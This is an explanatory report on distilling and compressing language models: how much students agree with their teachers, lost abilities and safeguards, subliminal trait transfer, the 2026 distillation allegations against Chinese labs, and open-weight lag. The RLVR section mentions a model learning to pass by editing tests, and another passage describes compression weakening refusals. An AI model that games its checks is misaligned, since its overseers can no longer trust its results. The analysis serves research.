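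On handwritten digits, a student with the same design as its teacher agreed with it on over 99 percent of test images, given enough extra images to learn from. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, a student that also shared its teacher's design agreed with it far less often. This student was large enough to represent the teacher exactly, so Stanton and colleagues mainly blame the training process, which failed to find weights that matched the teacher's behaviour.

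Matching the teacher less closely didn't always make the student worse. The CIFAR-100 student was at first more accurate than its teacher, and it lost accuracy as extra images brought its predictions closer to the teacher's. When the teacher was a group of three networks, which is more accurate than a single network, closer agreement made the student slightly better.

Later results also differ on whether students that agree more with their teacher perform better. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) finds that when teacher and student share the same architecture, students that agree more with the teacher gain more from distillation, although they never agree with it completely. In language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) finds only a weak relation between agreement and the student's score. On two sets of arithmetic problems, students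 that agreed more tended to score lower.

Students seem to pick up their teachers' mistakes. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) compares classifiers for particle-physics data. In all 30 teacher-student pairs, the student repeated more of the teacher's mistakes when it was distilled than when it was trained without a teacher. A distilled model can therefore differ from its teacher on many questions and still share more of the teacher's errors than an independent model would.

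### Flips after quantization

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, counted how many of a language model's answers flipped after quantization. On seven tasks, six quantization schemes changed accuracy by at most 2 percent but flipped up to 13.6 percent of answers. Only one of the six, GPTQ with 8-bit weights, left almost every answer unchanged.

The balance between gains and losses is surprising because a wrong answer to a four-option question can change to any of three others, only one of which is right. But rounding changes wrong answers more easily than right ones, because they have a smaller margin, the gap between the model's probabilities for its best and second-best options. On MMLU, the margin in Llama 2 70B averaged 0.43 for wrong answers and 0.76 for right ones.

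One 4-bit scheme changed 5.0 percent of this model's right answers and 13.2 percent of its wrong ones. At those rates, on a 1,000-question test with 600 right answers, 30 right answers and 53 wrong ones would change. If half of the 53 became right, the score would fall by only three or four questions.

Many flips therefore occur where the original model was close to guessing, and a user may not miss those answers much. But 12 to 30 percent of answers flipped on GSM8K, where the model has to work through several steps, compared with 2 to 4 percent on trivia questions. Dutta and colleagues also had GPT-4 grade the models' conversations, and models with many flips did significantly worse.

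### The newest measurements

Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, tested 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 open models and counted how often each copy's most likely next token differed from the original's on the same text. That share was almost equal to the average total variation between their next-token probabilities, with a median ratio of 1.05. An average total variation of 0.05 therefore means that the most likely token differs at roughly one position in twenty.

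KL divergence is easier to misread because, by Felicio's rule, the number of changed choices grows with its square root. Reducing the divergence to a quarter therefore only halves the changes. NVIDIA's 4-bit model had a divergence about 78 times lower when trained to match the original than when trained on text, which would reduce the number of changed choices by a factor of about nine.

The divergence is also a poor way to compare results from different reports. When Felicio compared copies across models and texts, the copy with the lower divergence had changed more choices in 10.8 percent of cases. That figure fell to 1.3 percent when total variation was used instead of the divergence.

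Neither the divergence nor the share of changed token choices measures whether the changes do harm. Two pruned copies of Gemma-3-4B had the same divergence on GSM8K and changed nearly the same share of token choices, but one lost 33.3 points of accuracy and the other gained 4.8. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about KL divergence in quantized models. Very small divergences seem safe, however. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that every model tested kept its accuracy while the divergence stayed below 0.01. In Felicio's experiments, simple 4-bit rounding had a median divergence of 0.108, about ten times that level, although the two figures come from different texts.

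Felicio didn't test distilled models. Her method also leaves out the effect of one changed token on the text that follows it.

### Losses by kind of ability

von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UniComp*, ran the same tests on quantized, pruned and distilled models. The table gives some of their scores for Llama 3.1 8B. Global-MMLU-Lite is a multilingual version of MMLU, IFBench tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and BBQ tests whether it falls back on social stereotypes. The last two rows are NVIDIA's pruned Minitron models.

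| Version | MMLU | Global-MMLU-Lite | GSM8K | IFBench | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.4 | 56.0 | 76.8 | 28.3 | 79.2 |
| 4-bit weights, AWQ | 61.2 | 54.2 | 73.3 | 28.3 | 76.1 |
| 4-bit weights, GPTQ | 61.4 | 49.3 | 71.6 | 25.3 | 72.9 |
| 8-bit weights and activations | 58.8 | 51.5 | 73.1 | 27.3 | 56.8 |
| Minitron, fewer layers | 60.9 | 42.8 | 30.0 | 14.0 | 44.0 |
| Minitron, narrower layers | 58.0 | 42.5 | 51.6 | 12.7 | 43.2 |

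The Minitron model with fewer layers scores almost as well as the original on MMLU but less than half as well on GSM8K, so a developer who looked only at MMLU would miss the loss.

**Rare facts.** Multiple-choice tests like MMLU probably understate how much knowledge a model loses, because a model can recognise an answer it can no longer produce. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (Sathyanarayanan and Xu, 2026) tested four small models on trivia questions without answer options, after quantizing their activations to 4 bits and tuning the settings. Perplexity, which is e raised to the cross-entropy, rose by 6 to 16 percent, while accuracy fell by 10 to 23 percent. The models lost three to seventeen times as many answers as they gained, so gains and losses did not cancel out as they did in the multiple-choice tests.

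Most of the lost facts were obscure. Quantization removed facts that none of the other three models knew six to eight times as often as facts that all three knew. But *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) cites a study of three models and eleven compression methods in which accuracy fell proportionally more on questions about popular subjects. The two studies define rarity differently, which may explain some of the conflict. *Through a Compressed Lens* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found modest losses of factual recall overall, larger losses in smaller models, and occasional gains.

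The 4-bit GPTQ model matches the original on MMLU but loses almost 7 points on the multilingual version, and the Minitron models lose about 13. The sample text that developers use for compression may be part of the reason. Von Rad and colleagues cite earlier work in which different sample text improved multilingual results. These averages don't show whether less common languages lose more than widely spoken ones.

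In Sathyanarayanan and Xu's tests, compressed models' scores fell by 8 to 15 percent on questions about documents of up to 8,000 tokens, compared with at most 6 percent on questions about a short passage. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization* finds that retrieval is the ability least sensitive to disturbance, but it tested whether models could find facts planted in a long text. Finding one planted fact is easier than combining several from a real document. These results don't show how compression affects performance on inputs far longer than 8,000 tokens, which many current models accept.

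**Calibration.** A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80 percent of the answers it gives an 80 percent probability are right. According to *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026), Proskurina and colleagues found that 4-bit GPTQ lowers a model's confidence in the right answer, mostly where the original was already unsure. This doesn't show that calibration gets worse, because lower confidence could improve the calibration of an overconfident model. The evidence here is weaker still for distilled language models, because the studies of agreement measure answers and scores rather than calibration.

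Small losses could add up over the many steps of a long agentic task. If the original model gets each step right 99.5 percent of the time and the compressed model 99 percent, their chances of completing 100 steps without an error are 61 and 37 percent. Real agents can notice and correct mistakes, so this arithmetic may exaggerate the difference. *UniComp*, by von Rad and colleagues, cites a study of compressed agents by Dong and others (2025), but its own tests are mostly questions and short instructions. A convincing study would run the original and the compressed model on the same hours-long tasks and compare how many each finishes.

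**Unfamiliar tasks.** The same study provides indirect evidence that compression favours the abilities developers test for. Pruned models did up to 50 percent better at reasoning when the researchers used reasoning examples to decide what to prune. Abilities that the examples don't cover lack this protection. The Minitron models' IFBench scores fell by half or more, although some of that drop may come from differences in later training. None of these results directly measures how well a compressed model learns a task that neither it nor its original has seen.

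### The 2023 imitation study

Gudibande and colleagues (2023) gave a well-known warning about distilled models in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Human raters judged the results competitive with ChatGPT, but more targeted tests showed that the models had closed little or none of the gap to ChatGPT on tasks that the training data didn't cover well. The models had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its factual knowledge, and the raters often missed the difference. The researchers concluded that developers of open models should concentrate on better base models.

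Reasoning distillation later produced better results on tasks with checkable answers. DeepSeek-R1's 32-billion-parameter student solved most of the AIME 2024 problems, which a model can't do by copying style. But it started from a much stronger base model than those available in 2023, and it trained on worked solutions instead of ordinary chat. Its training data also included many problems like those on the test, so the 2023 result about tasks outside the training data could still hold.

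*Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) describes much the same weakness in a 600-million-parameter student model that summarises and classifies news articles. Distillation closed 58 percent of the gap to the teacher in summary quality but only about a third of the gap in classification. The student learned to write specific summaries that captured an article's main argument, but not to stay faithful to the source, and it still invented details when the article was short.

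### The White House memorandum and GLM 5.1

On 23 April 2026, a White House memorandum about unauthorised distillation by foreign companies said that the resulting models "do not replicate the full performance of the original" and only appear comparable on select benchmarks. A day later, *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) replied that this had been true a few months earlier but was no longer always true.

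Lebovic's main example is GLM 5.1, a Chinese model that critics say was distilled from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. He gave both models ten hacking scenarios based on vulnerabilities his team had found, including one that let an attacker take over accounts at a large American bank. GLM 5.1 did better. The vulnerabilities weren't public, so GLM's developer couldn't have trained it on the answers. Lebovic reports similar results for Qwen 3.6 Plus, and says that a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters beat Opus 4.6 in some scenarios.

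This is good evidence against the claim that such models only look strong on public benchmarks, but it is weak evidence about distillation. Nobody outside GLM 5.1's developer knows how much of the model's training used Claude's outputs, if any did, and Lebovic had no version trained without them for comparison. The developer may have added the hacking skill through its own reinforcement learning. Safeguards could also have affected the scores if one model refused to attempt attacks more often than the other.

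The memorandum's claim is plausible if "full performance" means everything the original can do. Lebovic says that the small Qwen model can't simply replace Opus, and that the earlier Qwen 3.5 did well on public benchmarks but badly on his test. But a government judging how dangerous a distilled model is needs to know about particular skills, and hacking is one of the most important. The memorandum's claim doesn't imply that a distilled model must be worse at hacking.

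### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also pick up traits that its developer never meant to pass on. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called one form of this subliminal learning, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the set-up. Researchers tell a teacher that it is obsessed with cats, for example, and have it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then train a student on only these lists, which never mention cats, and the student sometimes names cats as its favourite animal.

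Cloud and colleagues found this effect when the teacher and student shared a base model, but not when their base models differed. The instruction about cats changes the teacher's behaviour, including, very slightly, the numbers it chooses. When a student that started from the same weights learns to produce those numbers, its weights shift in a direction that also makes it more like the teacher in other ways. In a model with different weights, the same numbers would push the weights in a direction unrelated to cats.

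The effect has appeared in GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B. It may be less general than this list suggests, because *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a common method of training adapters. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't easily check this explanation for the GPT models.

If subliminal learning requires a shared base model, it poses little risk to a company that distils a rival's model into its own base model. The same applies to most small students of a large teacher, since models of different sizes have different weights. The risk is greater for a company that uses one version of a model to train another from the same base. Ordinary imitation doesn't require a shared base, so any student can learn a bias or bad habit that is visible in the teacher's text.

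### Do refusals and other safeguards survive?

von Rad and colleagues tested compressed models on 30 datasets covering safety, fairness, privacy and related qualities. They conclude that a compressed model can keep its performance without keeping its safety. This doesn't mean that compression always weakens safeguards, only that a developer can't infer their condition from benchmark scores.

The safety score can also hide a change because it averages resistance to attempts to trick the model, refusal of harmful requests, and willingness to answer harmless questions that sound dangerous. A compressed model that refused more of everything would do better on harmful requests and worse on harmless ones, so its average might barely move. A developer would need separate refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests to see the change.

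The BBQ scores in the table show a clearer loss. Quantizing weights and activations to 8 bits left Llama 3.1 8B with about 97 percent of its performance on knowledge tests but lowered its BBQ score from 79.2 to 56.8. Some models are less fragile, such as Qwen2.5-7B, which lost less than 4 points on BBQ after the researchers pruned half of its weights.

*Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) finds that answers about social groups flip mostly where the model was uncertain, and that 4-bit quantization changes the probabilities much more than 8-bit does. The changes average out to near zero but can affect some groups more than others. A developer who checked only the average bias could miss that a model had become worse for one group and better for another.

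Compression can also affect reward models, which developers use to judge other models' answers. In *The Vulnerability Window* (2026), compressing a 3-billion-parameter reward model to 4 bits changed 2.68 percent of its choices between two answers, while its accuracy fell by only 0.34 points, a drop that could be due to chance. In that model and a related one, over 95 percent of the changed choices were between answers that the original had scored similarly.

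In distillation, a student trained only on a teacher's maths solutions gets no examples of refusals. It also doesn't inherit any separate filter that the teacher's owner uses to block dangerous requests. It is therefore reasonable to expect a model distilled from a rival to lack many of the rival's safeguards, but this is an inference, not a measured result. To test it, researchers would need to compare refusal rates for the teacher, the student and the student's base model before distillation. The base model matters because it may have had safeguards of its own, which the new training could have weakened.

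## Can a distilled model keep up once access to the teacher ends?

The owner of a distilled model can keep improving it after losing access to the teacher, most easily on tasks where a program can check the answers. It is much less clear whether the owner would keep pace with the laboratories that train the strongest models. In 2026, American companies and security agencies accused Chinese laboratories of relying on American models as teachers, but those laboratories have not yet gone without such teachers long enough to show what they could do alone.

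### Improving a student without its teacher

The owner can train the student on its own attempts with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero. This needs a steady supply of suitable problems, because as the student improves, more of the old ones become too easy to teach it anything. Programming and agent tasks also need an environment, which is a working copy of some software with a test of whether the student did the job. Skilled people have to build these environments carefully, because if the student can pass by editing the test instead of repairing the program, training will teach it to edit tests. RLVR helps much less with tasks that don't have a checkable answer.

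A simpler method is to have the student answer each problem many times, keep the answers that pass the check, and train it on them as though a teacher had written them. With enough attempts, the student will usually find a right answer even to a problem it rarely solves. The next version should solve the problem more often, and the owner can then repeat the process.

Errors in the checker limit this method most on hard problems. Suppose the checker wrongly accepts 2 percent of bad answers. On a problem that the student solves 80 percent of the time, more than 99 percent of the accepted answers are right. On a problem it solves 1 percent of the time, only about a third are right. The student therefore trains mostly on wrong answers for the problems where it has the most to learn.

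The owner can also pay people to write solutions. American laboratories do this on a large scale through contractors such as Scale, Surge and Mercor, which hire specialists in fields like medicine and finance to solve tasks and write down their reasoning. Human experts can demonstrate skills that the student never discovers by itself and that no program can check, but they are expensive. Suppose an owner wants 800,000 worked solutions, about as many samples as DeepSeek used in one stage of making R1. If each took an expert one hour at $100 an hour, the set would cost $80 million. A model priced at $25 per million tokens could write the same number of solutions, at 10,000 tokens each, for $200,000. These prices are illustrative, but they explain why a laboratory might prefer a model as its teacher even if it could hire enough people.

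The owner can give the student a search tool for looking up facts. A search index can hold far more than a small student's weights, and the owner can update it without retraining. But the student still has to choose useful search terms, identify reliable pages and combine what it finds. Compressed models also tend to lose more accuracy on long documents than on short passages. Search doesn't give the student new skills. It also makes the student depend on an outside service at run time, unless the index fits on the same device.

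### Training on a model's own output

RLVR and filtering both train a model on text it has written itself. Shumailov and colleagues warned about this in their 2024 paper *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a 125-million-parameter language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write replacement text, trained the next version on that text, and repeated the process. By the ninth round, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When they kept a tenth of the original text in the training data, the model got only slightly worse.

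Rare material tends to disappear first. Suppose one in every 1,000 texts that a model writes mentions a particular fact. If the owner collects 1,000 texts for the next version, there is a 37 percent chance that none of them mentions it. If none does, later versions have nowhere to learn it from. The owner can delay the loss by collecting more text, or prevent it by keeping the original text in the data.

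Few owners would throw away their original data, as this experiment requires. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues studied both replacing the old data each round and adding to it. In a simple linear model, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of rounds. If the owner adds to the data instead, the newest data makes up 1/n of the total in round n, and the error it contributes shrinks as 1/n². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below π²/6, so the error never exceeds about 1.64 times its first value. They also found that small language models got worse when the old data was replaced, but not when new data was added to it.

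Checking the new text also helps. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues proved in *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) that, for a simple classifier, discarding bad synthetic examples can prevent collapse. The checker can make some mistakes as long as it is accurate enough.

A student trained with RLVR gets new information from the checker in every round, so the 2024 warning doesn't directly apply to it. However, the checker protects only correctness. If several methods solve a problem and the student strongly prefers one, most accepted answers will use it, and later versions may lose the others. Skills that nobody tests can also fade. An owner can reduce these losses by keeping older and human-written text in the training data.

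### The 2026 allegations

The closest thing to a real case of lost access is the dispute over laboratories that distil a rival's model without permission. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, February 2026) alleges that three Chinese laboratories violated Anthropic's terms by collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributes over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. According to Anthropic, the recent advances of such laboratories depend "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models.

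Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, estimated in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs* that Moonshot and MiniMax collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set contained 20 billion tokens, and Lambert thinks a set ten times as large would be very reasonable. He considered DeepSeek's share too small to have a noticeable effect.

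Lambert's estimate depends heavily on the guess about length. An agent working on a long task produces many exchanges, and each may repeat much of the text before it, so the amount of distinct text could be much smaller. But a tenth of the estimate would be roughly as much text as the whole Olmo 3 set.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives newer and mostly larger counts. The rows of this table cover different periods, so they can't be used to compare the laboratories' total use of Claude.

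| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

If these counts are right, Lambert's judgement about DeepSeek is out of date, because there were about 80 times as many exchanges in two weeks of July as Anthropic had reported in February. But an exchange doesn't necessarily become a training example. Anthropic says that DeepSeek and Moonshot passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, and it claims only that Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of the answers. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected.

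On 8 September, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations in a joint advisory. MeriTalk reports that they named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and said these companies had extracted billions of tokens over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. According to CyberScoop, the agencies wrote that distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. Later that month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling OpenAI's models on a wide scale, Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

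Outsiders can't check Anthropic's counts, which come from its own logs. Anthropic competes with the laboratories it accuses, and it says distillation strengthens the case for restricting chip exports to China, a policy it already supported. That doesn't make the counts wrong, and several accusers have described similar activity, but only the accused laboratories know what they did with the text.

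There is a little evidence that some models were distilled from Claude. According to SoylentNews, a study by Berczi and Kim found that Z.ai's GLM 5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 sometimes call themselves Claude. When the researchers told GLM 5.2 that it was Claude, it gave uncensored answers to 85 percent of sensitive questions about China, up from 17 percent. Kimi's censorship hardly changed. Berczi and Kim say that this is "not proof of a distillation". A model can also pick up Claude's name and manner from text on the web.

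### China's response

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes a ministry spokesperson who described distillation as common practice among AI companies worldwide and said some American firms had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The ministry also threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies over distillation. The foreign ministry credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance", according to an Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast, *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). The six companies did not respond to requests for comment, according to NDTV Profit's *'China Willing' To Hold AI Talks With US Despite Row Over Models*.

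The ministry is right that American companies also distil Chinese models. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) relays a claim that the American company Thinking Machines used several models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data for its Inkling model. That example is relevant to whether the United States applies a double standard, but neither it nor the ministry's defence of distillation as normal shows how well Chinese laboratories would do without American models.

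### How much does the teacher contribute?

According to CyberScoop, the agencies argue that distillation on this scale must be a critical part of China's AI policy. The scale does suggest that the laboratories find American outputs useful, since they go to considerable trouble to get them. But it could also reflect the low price. If a model's solutions cost a four-hundredth as much as an expert's, a laboratory will use the model for nearly everything it can, including work it could do without one.

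Lambert doesn't consider distillation crucial to what Chinese laboratories can achieve. His main reason is that the best models now need large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model has to learn from its own attempts. Generating those attempts takes most of the compute, and a rival's answers can't replace them. Text from a teacher mostly helps before this stage, by giving the model enough skill to start succeeding. R1-Zero showed that a strong base model can start reinforcement learning without that text.

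Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, makes the opposite argument in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*. He says that laboratories increasingly stay ahead through reinforcement learning, and that distillation extracts the abilities it produces. DeepSeek's experiment with a 32-billion-parameter model supports his argument, because the version trained on R1's solutions got much of the benefit of R1's reinforcement learning without repeating it.

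A teacher can also help with a student's reinforcement learning without writing the student's attempts. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, Alibaba used it to develop training environments, and Zhipu used it to write tasks and tests. If so, Lambert's point about a model's own attempts is correct but covers only part of the process, and a laboratory that lost its teacher would also need new graders and people to write the tasks.

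Lambert also describes distillation as a way to get more computing power, since Chinese laboratories have too few chips and can pay an American company to generate text on its chips. But the main attraction is probably that the text comes from a better model than the laboratories have. Generating 400 billion tokens with DeepSeek's V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, would take about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 1 percent of the compute DeepSeek used to pretrain it. The real share of chip time would be higher, because chips work less efficiently when generating text than when training, and a developer may discard most of what it generates. Even so, a large laboratory could probably spare the compute.

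Klein called the gains from distillation "meaningful" and "substantial" but said that Anthropic couldn't quantify them precisely. Lambert agrees that collecting a leading model's answers can quickly produce very large gains in a skill that a lab hasn't yet learned to train for. So both sides expect a lab without a teacher to take longer, at least to learn new skills. They disagree about how much longer, and nobody has published a measurement.

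The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said that Chinese companies "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us". That doesn't follow, since student models sometimes outperform their teachers. Lambert points out that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and he believes this was partly because Anthropic had distilled Sonnet well from versions of Opus.

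### GLM-5.3

Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and changed only the training that followed. According to Lambert's *GLM-5.3* in Interconnects, the model has about 750 billion parameters, a third as many as Kimi K3. It beats Kimi K3 on many benchmarks, and on some it beats Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Z.ai attributes the improvement to more environments, more varied tasks and more compute. Lambert takes this as evidence that Z.ai used reinforcement learning, and argues that a laboratory can't simply distil environments or the infrastructure to run them.

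According to Anthropic's September report, Z.ai, known in China as Zhipu, also collected solutions to computer-security problems from another American laboratory's best model before the release and had Claude Opus 4.6 grade them. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports that an American government centre later judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity released so far.

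Both accounts could be true. Z.ai says all it did was scale up the later training, but that training can include a teacher's solutions, tasks and grades. The security result doesn't distinguish between the accounts either, because Zhipu may have needed the American answers to reach that level, or its own reinforcement learning may have produced most of the skill.

Lambert offers several other reasons for Z.ai's success. The GLM models handle only text, and he thinks GLM-5.3 is probably good at a narrower range of tasks than its American rivals. Z.ai may also focus slightly more on public benchmarks. Chinese laboratories have also begun to buy training environments from American data companies, perhaps the same ones that American laboratories use. Lambert is unsure how large this trade is. If it is large, Chinese laboratories may depend on American work in a way that restrictions on distillation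 wouldn't affect.

### What happens when access shrinks

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic said that new defences had reduced the number of Claude's reasoning tokens extracted in distillation campaigns by 90 to 99 percent, according to *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. CNN Chile adds that Anthropic measured the drop on its own platform, while distillers also use other companies' services. Anthropic can't count extraction it fails to detect, and it admits that it hasn't yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get round the defences.

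A 99 percent cut in volume may also reduce the benefit by much less than 99 percent. One percent of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges is about 1.5 million, and Microsoft needed only about a million solutions to make a new model match an older one. The comparison is rough, because one long agent task can take many exchanges and many exchanges contain nothing worth training on. But Anthropic says its research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

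The effect of losing access to a teacher is hard to test because a laboratory can switch to another one. In June, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the South China Morning Post that Chinese developers "might find it nearly impossible" to speed up their own work with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had just released with stricter limits on such use. Anthropic says that Zhipu gave up trying to learn security skills from Fable, which partly supports his prediction. But Zhipu then turned to Opus 4.6 and another company's model, and GLM-5.3 still came close to the best American models on benchmarks. Its success shows only that a laboratory can keep up without one particular teacher.

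Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 also provide little evidence about the effects of a wider loss of access. Both came out after Anthropic's February accusations, but by Anthropic's counts the laboratories were still collecting its models' answers on a large scale in June and July. The October defences are too recent for anyone to have trained and released a major model entirely under them.

Future releases will be hard to interpret too, because the laboratories still have the text they collected and can train every new model on it. That text will become less useful as American models improve, but nobody knows how quickly. The laboratories may also have other teachers. The advisory says that they distilled GPT, Gemini and Grok models as well as Claude. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that once one Chinese developer has absorbed an American model's abilities, others can freely distil them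 from that developer's model. A laboratory could therefore keep learning from Claude indirectly without ever querying it again.

Release timing also distorts the comparison. Lambert thinks Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic often take months and have much better models internally. A Chinese model can therefore match the best public American model and still be well behind the best unreleased one. If American companies released their models sooner, Chinese models would immediately seem to fall behind, even if Chinese laboratories had lost no access to their teachers.

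## How soon does a frontier capability appear in a small model?

In the first half of 2026, the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were about four to six months behind the best closed models on a broad index of benchmarks. Many of them are very large. The only series limited to models that fit on a single gaming graphics card shows a lag of 6 to 12 months, and its data end in August 2025. None of the series shows how much of the catching up is due to distillation.

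### Looking backwards and looking forwards

Most published lags are measured backwards from a model's release. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) defines the gap as D − T, where D is the model's release date and T is the earliest date on which any closed model had reached the same score. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier. By the time GLM-5.2 was released, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

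This doesn't measure the forward-looking lag, which is how long Z.ai will need to reach 60. That depends on how fast Z.ai improves from here. The two lags would be equal if every follower moved through the same scores at the same pace as the leader did, but they can differ a lot when the frontier has just risen sharply.

scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, estimates both for Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026. The measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts models on a single scale and allows for the difficulty of each benchmark. K3's preliminary score was 155.5, between those of two OpenAI models released on 5 February and 5 March. Its backward-looking lag was therefore 4.4 to 5.3 months.

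Anthropic's Mythos Preview, launched on 7 April, had an estimated score of 161. Moonshot would reach that score around 23 December if its own trend continued, 5.3 months after K3 and 8.6 months after Mythos Preview. The trend for Chinese models as a whole gives a date of March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview. These forecasts are uncertain, partly because Anthropic published Mythos Preview's score only on its own version of the index, and outsiders had to convert it.

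Extrapolating the backward-looking lag is also risky. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) fitted a line to the shrinking lag on the Artificial Analysis index and found that it would reach zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin doubted this result because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed just under five months. On that date, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

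### Open-weight models

Epoch AI, the research institute that maintains the ECI, measured how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it found the most recent date on which the best closed model wasn't significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. To allow for noise, it resampled the benchmark scores many times and counted the open model as level with a closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the resamples. The average lag was four months. The average difference in ECI score was 8 points, with a 90 percent interval of 7 to 11.

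Five percent is a lenient standard. If the open model must have the higher score, the lag grows to six months. A rough calculation also supports the longer figure. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate a rise of 8 points takes about seven months. The true lag may be longer still, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed laboratories don't always release their best models.

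The overall lag shows little sign of shrinking. Epoch AI found an average lag of three months and about 7 points for January 2023 to October 2025.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked at hacking alone. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro at 4 to 7 months behind the frontier. The gap was 6 to 10 months for the models AISI tested through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. V4-Pro matched one released five months before it.

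AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network. It estimates that the 32-step attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't at the frontier of hacking ability. V4-Pro's lag on this attack was therefore more than seven months, outside the headline range. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has fewer such tests and a model may stall from poor planning rather than a lack of hacking skill. It also warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities.

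Neither model had to match the large jump in hacking ability that closed models made in April 2026. Kimi K3, released in July, was still well short of it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by AISI and its American counterpart, found K3 significantly below the newest closed models. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that GLM-5.3 lagged by six to seven months on Epoch AI's separate index of hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also found a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture.

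### Models that fit on one graphics card

A short lag for open-weight models doesn't mean that small models quickly gain frontier abilities. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which at 4 bits each take up 1,400 GB, the combined memory of about 44 top gaming cards. K3's lag measures how long Moonshot took to catch up with its rivals using a very large model.

Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models able to run on a single gaming graphics card matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. The largest of these models had about 33 billion parameters, and one such card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, then cost under $2,500. For example, a Qwen3 model with 31 billion parameters, released in July 2025, scored 53 on the version of the Artificial Analysis index then in use. OpenAI's o1 had scored 52 in December 2024, nearly eight months earlier.

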